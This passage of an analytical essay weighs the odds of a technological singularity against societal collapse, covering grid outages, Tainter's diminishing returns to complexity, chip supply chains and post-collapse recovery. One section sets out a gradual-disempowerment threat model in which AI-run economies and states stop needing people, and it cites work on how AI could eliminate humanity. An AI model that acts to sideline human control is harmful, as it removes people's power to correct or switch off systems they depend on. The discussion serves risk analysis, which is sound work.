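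A fall of nearly half in crop production would not necessarily leave half of humanity without food. In 2013 Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated that people directly eat about 55% of the calories in the world's crops. Animals eat another 36% and return about an eighth of those calories as meat, milk and eggs, so people get about 59% in total. If people ate all the crops themselves, a 35% fall in production would leave 65%, slightly more than they get now. A 48% fall would leave 52%, about a tenth less than they get now.

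This calculation makes the deliberately generous assumptions that people can share food across the world without modern transport, waste no more than before, and eat every crop now fed to animals. In practice, food would pile up in some regions while cities elsewhere starved. David Denkenberger, one of Moersdorf's coauthors, has argued in other work that prepared societies could feed almost everyone without industry, for instance by planting more land and running trucks on gas made from wood. Few places have made such preparations, so although the calculation shows that mass starvation is avoidable in principle, people might not avoid it.

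*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers the reverse disaster, in which all farming stops but infrastructure survives. Food factories might help in that case but would be little use after a worldwide loss of power, so plans for one disaster may fail in the other.

### Resilience or growing exposure?

So far modern societies have restored service after every large outage, or at least kept functioning without it. Optimists see this as evidence of resilience. Pessimists reply that each repair lets people become more dependent on the technology, until it fails in a way they cannot repair. An opinion piece in Common Dreams about the CrowdStrike outage, for instance, suggests that we may be building civilization on "a foundation of sand".

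The absence of a collapse so far is weak evidence against a future one. If the yearly chance of a collapse were 0.5%, fifty years would pass without one about 78% of the time. The smaller failures are more informative because they show where damage stopped and why. In most of them, the equipment survived, people could work on many faults at once, and help came from outside.

People also adapt when machines fail. Manheim argues that we should therefore judge the fragility of machines together with that of the organizations around them. On this view, quick repair is a real strength. He also warns that automation can weaken people's ability to adapt by leaving fewer of them able to act. The Iberian cascade was too fast for operators to stop by hand, but they still had to restore the grid afterward.

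Some trends support the optimists. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) reports that better preparation and power from other regions helped American grid operators avoid planned blackouts in bitter cold. Such preparation matters because a winter storm in February 2021 brought the Texas grid within about five minutes of total failure. Operators prevented it by cutting power to millions of people, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm.

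Other trends look worse. The research group Agora Energiewende notes that Spain's safety margins had shrunk over time without anyone correcting them. In the United States, the average length of a customer's longest outage rose from 8.1 hours in 2022 to 12.8 hours by mid-2025, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* (2026). Extreme weather caused almost half of the outages, so the increase may reflect storms more than complexity.

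Counts of cloud outages are similarly hard to interpret. A tracker cited by Financial Express lists 62 major outages since January 2020, including 18 between January and November 10, 2026. That is about seven a year before 2026 and an annual rate of about 21 in 2026. The increase could reflect greater fragility, better records, or growth in cloud services.

New connections can also create new weak points. On July 22, 2026, a huge amount of electricity demand suddenly disconnected from the largest American grid, and sensors detected the disturbance from Washington to Chicago. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) places the center of the disturbance in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The cause was unknown at the time, but regulators were already worried that many data centers could switch off together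 and destabilize the grid.

Software failures can now also spoil food. In October 2026, cyberattacks reportedly disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets (Business Standard, *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026*, 2026). The same month, an attack on the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize interrupted online services and supplies, but its shops stayed open. To judge whether incidents like these are becoming more dangerous, we need to know how close they came to exhausting stocks or preventing repair.

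The two readings make different predictions about measurements that regulators could collect:

| Measurement | If resilience is growing | If hidden exposure is growing |
|---|---|---|
| Small outages | Fewer, or quicker to repair | Fewer, or quicker to repair |
| Largest outages, allowing for growth in use | Smaller and shorter | Larger and longer |
| Tests of restarting without outside power | Succeed more often | Fail as often or more often |
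| Fuel, food and spare parts compared with repair times | Stocks cover more of the wait | Stocks cover less of the wait |
| Near misses | Stop with more margin to spare | Stop with less margin to spare |

Small outages could become rarer under either reading, so they cannot settle the question. The largest outages eventually would, but they are so infrequent that this could take decades.

Restart tests could provide an answer much sooner. The Iberian panel recommended realistic tests at least every three years, with batteries, pumps and different kinds of power stations. Regulators could require some of these tests to assume that neighboring grids and public phone networks are also down. They could publish the pass rate and how long the restarts took without naming the stations, since a list of failed stations would help an attacker.

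## Whether one outcome prevents or promotes the other

The chances of a singularity and of a collapse are probably related. Both may depend on how well societies solve problems, and either outcome could make the other more or less likely.

### Diminishing returns to complexity

Tainter argues that societies survive by solving problems, usually by becoming more complex. They add specialists, officials, rules and machines, all of which require labor, money or energy. Because people start with the solutions that need the fewest resources, later ones bring less benefit for the same resources. In *Social complexity and sustainability*, Tainter (2006) stresses that each step seems reasonable and within the society's means, and that the harm comes from all the steps together.

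His main example of collapse is the Western Roman Empire. It nearly fell apart in the third century, and its emperors responded by doubling the army and raising taxes. Peasants abandoned their land to escape the taxes. Eventually the government could not pay its mostly Germanic troops, who overthrew the last emperor in Italy in 476.

The table illustrates the argument with invented figures, in which the benefit is ten times the square root of complexity.

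| Complexity | 4 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Net benefit if each unit costs 1 | 16 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| Net benefit if each unit costs 0.5 | 18 | 32 | 37.5 | 42 | 48 | 50 |

If each unit of complexity uses one unit of resources, each added unit yields more than it uses until a society reaches 25 units. Beyond that, adding complexity still solves more problems but leaves the society with a smaller surplus, and at 100 units it has nothing to spare for a bad harvest or a war.

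Tainter thinks research also brings diminishing returns. The basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000, and the remaining diseases are harder to cure. According to Utah State University, he and his colleagues examined three million patents and found that research teams had grown since the 1970s while patents per inventor had fallen steeply. If he is right, a singularity is less likely because each advance will cost more than the last, an argument that resembles Allen's complexity brake applied to whole societies. A collapse would be more likely, because a society that spends more to maintain itself has smaller reserves.

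His measurements are less convincing than his historical account. He reports that the productivity of American health care fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982, but he calculates productivity by dividing life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health. If that share doubled, people would have to live twice as long to keep the index from falling. Research productivity can also fall while technology advances rapidly, as happened with computer chips.

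The exhaustion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain could also have weakened the state. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) points out that Tainter's 1988 book never mentions this. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021) says that evidence on how complexity changes over time is scarce.

Tainter does not think that diminishing returns always end in collapse. In the seventh century the Byzantine Empire lost its richest provinces and could no longer pay its army. It gave soldiers land instead, simplified its government, and after 840 nearly doubled in size. Modern European states instead kept adding complexity, using resources from overseas and later fossil and nuclear fuels, which Tainter attributes partly to luck. Tainter (1995), in *Sustainability of Complex Societies*, therefore names new energy as part of the solution for modern societies.

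Cheap machine intelligence could have a similar effect. In the last row of the table, it halves the cost of each unit of complexity. The best level of complexity then rises from 25 to 100, and the net benefit doubles. But if the machines failed and the old cost returned, a society at 100 would have no net benefit. Cheap intelligence could therefore postpone Tainter's problem while making people much more dependent on the machines. Some of the gain might be lost to arms races, where rivals match each other's spending and nobody ends up safer.

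### The few factories behind advanced AI

A collapse could prevent a singularity by cutting off the supply of chips and electricity. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, describe how the most advanced chips depend on a single Dutch company, ASML. It is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. These machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and ASML sold 44 of them in 2024.

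The research firm TrendForce estimated that the Taiwanese company TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025, and industry estimates usually put its share of the most advanced chips near 90%. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need.

AI also needs a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy, so a blockade could stop its chip plants without damaging them.

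An event far smaller than a collapse could therefore delay advanced AI by years. But the chip industry handles some shocks well. After a powerful earthquake struck Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its chipmaking machines running again within ten hours. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel have their own ultraviolet machines. Chinese manufacturers have made fairly advanced chips with older equipment, at a higher cost.

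Existing chips would also keep working for a while. If 9% of them failed each year and nobody could replace them, about half would remain after seven years. Researchers could use the remaining chips to look for better algorithms, as long as the power stayed on. If software can improve quickly without more chips, even the loss of every chip plant might come too late to prevent a singularity.

A collapse can prevent a singularity only by happening first, so timing matters as much as vulnerability. If each year had a 3% chance of a singularity and a 0.5% chance of a collapse, the collapse would come first about one time in seven.

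### Could AI make spare capacity cheap?

Advanced AI might instead end fragility. Manheim argues that collapse is inevitable only if resources stay scarce and weak points stay hard to find, and machines that did engineering cheaply could change both. They could search programs and supply chains for hidden points of failure. People could then replace expensive general precautions with backups for the parts that need them.

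Lower costs could also change what companies choose to buy. If AI cut the price of the backup system in the earlier example from $2 million a year to $400,000, the system would cost less than the $500,000 it saves the company. The company would then buy it to save money, and everyone else would benefit too.

But AI also makes it easier to manage with smaller reserves. Suppose a supermarket keeps four days of extra stock because its sales forecasts are often wrong. If AI halves the errors, the supermarket can keep two days of extra stock and run out no more often than before. Competitors that still keep four days have higher costs. But when a flood stops deliveries for longer than expected, the supermarket with two days of extra stock runs out before they do.

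Manheim's example of a future without abundance comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who imagines people copying human minds into computers. In this scenario, competition among the copies uses up the new wealth and leaves less for precautions than before.

Competition would probably lead firms to cut their reserves wherever they don't pay for the resulting damage. Regulators could require supermarkets to keep the four days of stock, and AI would make the rule cheaper to follow. Physical spares are harder to provide, because a better design for a transformer doesn't supply the steel, copper and factory time to build it. AI would also have to make manufacturing cheap.

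### Systems that no longer need people

People could also lose control of systems that never break down. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, labor receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Voting and boycotts also help to make institutions serve people, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for people may matter more. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

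They expect AI to remove this need by degrees:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, because those that don't lose business to rivals.
2. People earn less, so their spending has less influence on what the economy produces.
3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so they have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them.
4. Automated police and armies carry out orders that human officers might have refused.

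This can happen even if no machine seeks power and each does exactly what its owner asks. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains power over them just as it needs them less. Early prosperity would not be reassuring either, because in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during partial automation and then collapse before automation is complete.

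They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment would be relative if the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of it fell from nearly all to 5%. People would be about five times as rich but would direct little of what happened. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is thriving.

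The main economic objection is that people would still own property. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that some people would still have income from capital, and that AI could invest it for them. This is a good reason to doubt that machines would end up with all the wealth. But the post acknowledges that only a small fraction of people would own capital, so the rest might still lose influence to other people instead of machines. Owners would also depend on governments to enforce their property rights.

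*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. That reply is weaker, because Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue but doubt that votes would have much influence once the state could manage without the voters.

Their best evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little political power. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so strong institutions may survive a change in revenue. But Norway still needs its workers and taxes their wages, so it is an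 incomplete test. The proposed tax could make governments more dependent on AI for money, which is part of the problem.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that forecasts of people drifting into powerlessness unopposed include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. He expects people to notice what is happening, organize and fight back. Local opposition to data centers suggests he is partly right. He also thinks the mere expectation of a singularity could cause a social upheaval before the machines arrive. His objection is strong, but people's resistance would have to succeed while institutions still needed them.

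The process might start with people who use AI, before machines act alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, conjectures that current habits could lead to teams of people and AI outcompeting people working alone, even if the teams' output reflected human values less well.

Gradual disempowerment is not a collapse in Tainter's sense, because society could become more complex and its machines more reliable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that people might remain numerous and prosperous. It calls their disempowerment permanent only if they lose their influence over civilization and every realistic way of regaining it. Dependence alone doesn't lead to this, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. But dependence can weaken that power, because people can't credibly threaten to switch off a system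 if they would starve without it.

More reliable technology would reduce the risk of collapse but not the risk of disempowerment. It could even increase the risk of disempowerment, because people would have fewer reasons to keep alternatives. The two dangers would look most alike if disempowerment were absolute, because the economy might then stop maintaining the infrastructure that people need to live.

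### Would a collapse be permanent?

If a collapse came first, people might still rebuild and reach a singularity later. Vinge's "Wheel of Time" assumes repeated recoveries, but he also asked whether full recovery was possible, since history provides essentially one case to learn from. Haydn Belfield's 2023 chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* likewise treats survival and recovery as separate questions.

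The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed most people. Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers and engineers lacked, including improved crops, libraries, and tools and machines they could copy. They could also take refined metal from ruined cities instead of mining ore. Perhaps most important, they would know that engines, vaccines and electricity were possible.

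Fuel is the main reason to doubt that survivors of a collapse could rebuild an industrial society. In 1859 Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania at a depth of about 69 feet, but much of today's oil lies thousands of feet down, often under the sea. Miners have also used up many of the shallow coal seams that powered early industry. Wood is a poor substitute on a large scale. Britain mined roughly 15 million tons of coal in 1800. If an acre of managed woodland yields as much energy each year as a ton of coal, replacing that coal would have required 15 million acres, nearly half the area of England.

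The depletion of easily reached fossil fuels makes rebuilding after a collapse harder but probably not impossible. Large deposits of coal still lie near the surface, for example in Wyoming. Brazil makes some of its iron with charcoal, and a smaller population would have more woodland per person to make it from. Survivors might also be able to repair existing hydroelectric dams.

Lost knowledge might be a greater obstacle to rebuilding AI than to rebuilding industry. A book can explain a steam engine well enough for a good mechanic to build one. But ASML's chipmaking machines depend on thousands of suppliers and on skills that nobody has fully written down, and many digital records would become unreadable as the equipment needed to read them failed. Survivors would probably have to redevelop chipmaking in stages. Getting from James Watt's steam engine to today's AI originally took about 250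 years. It could be faster the second time if written knowledge survived, though scarce fuel could slow it down.

Even a modest chance of recovery makes a difference over the long run. Let s be the chance that a civilization reaches a singularity before it collapses, and q the chance that people rebuild after a collapse. If every civilization ends in one of these two ways and the chances never change, the chance of an eventual singularity is

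s / (1 − q × (1 − s))

With s at 50%, the result is 91% if q is 90%, 67% if q is 50%, and 50% if recovery is impossible. In reality, the chances would not stay constant, because each industrial civilization would leave less coal near the surface for the next. MacAskill considers this a reason, besides the harm to the climate, to leave easily mined coal in the ground.
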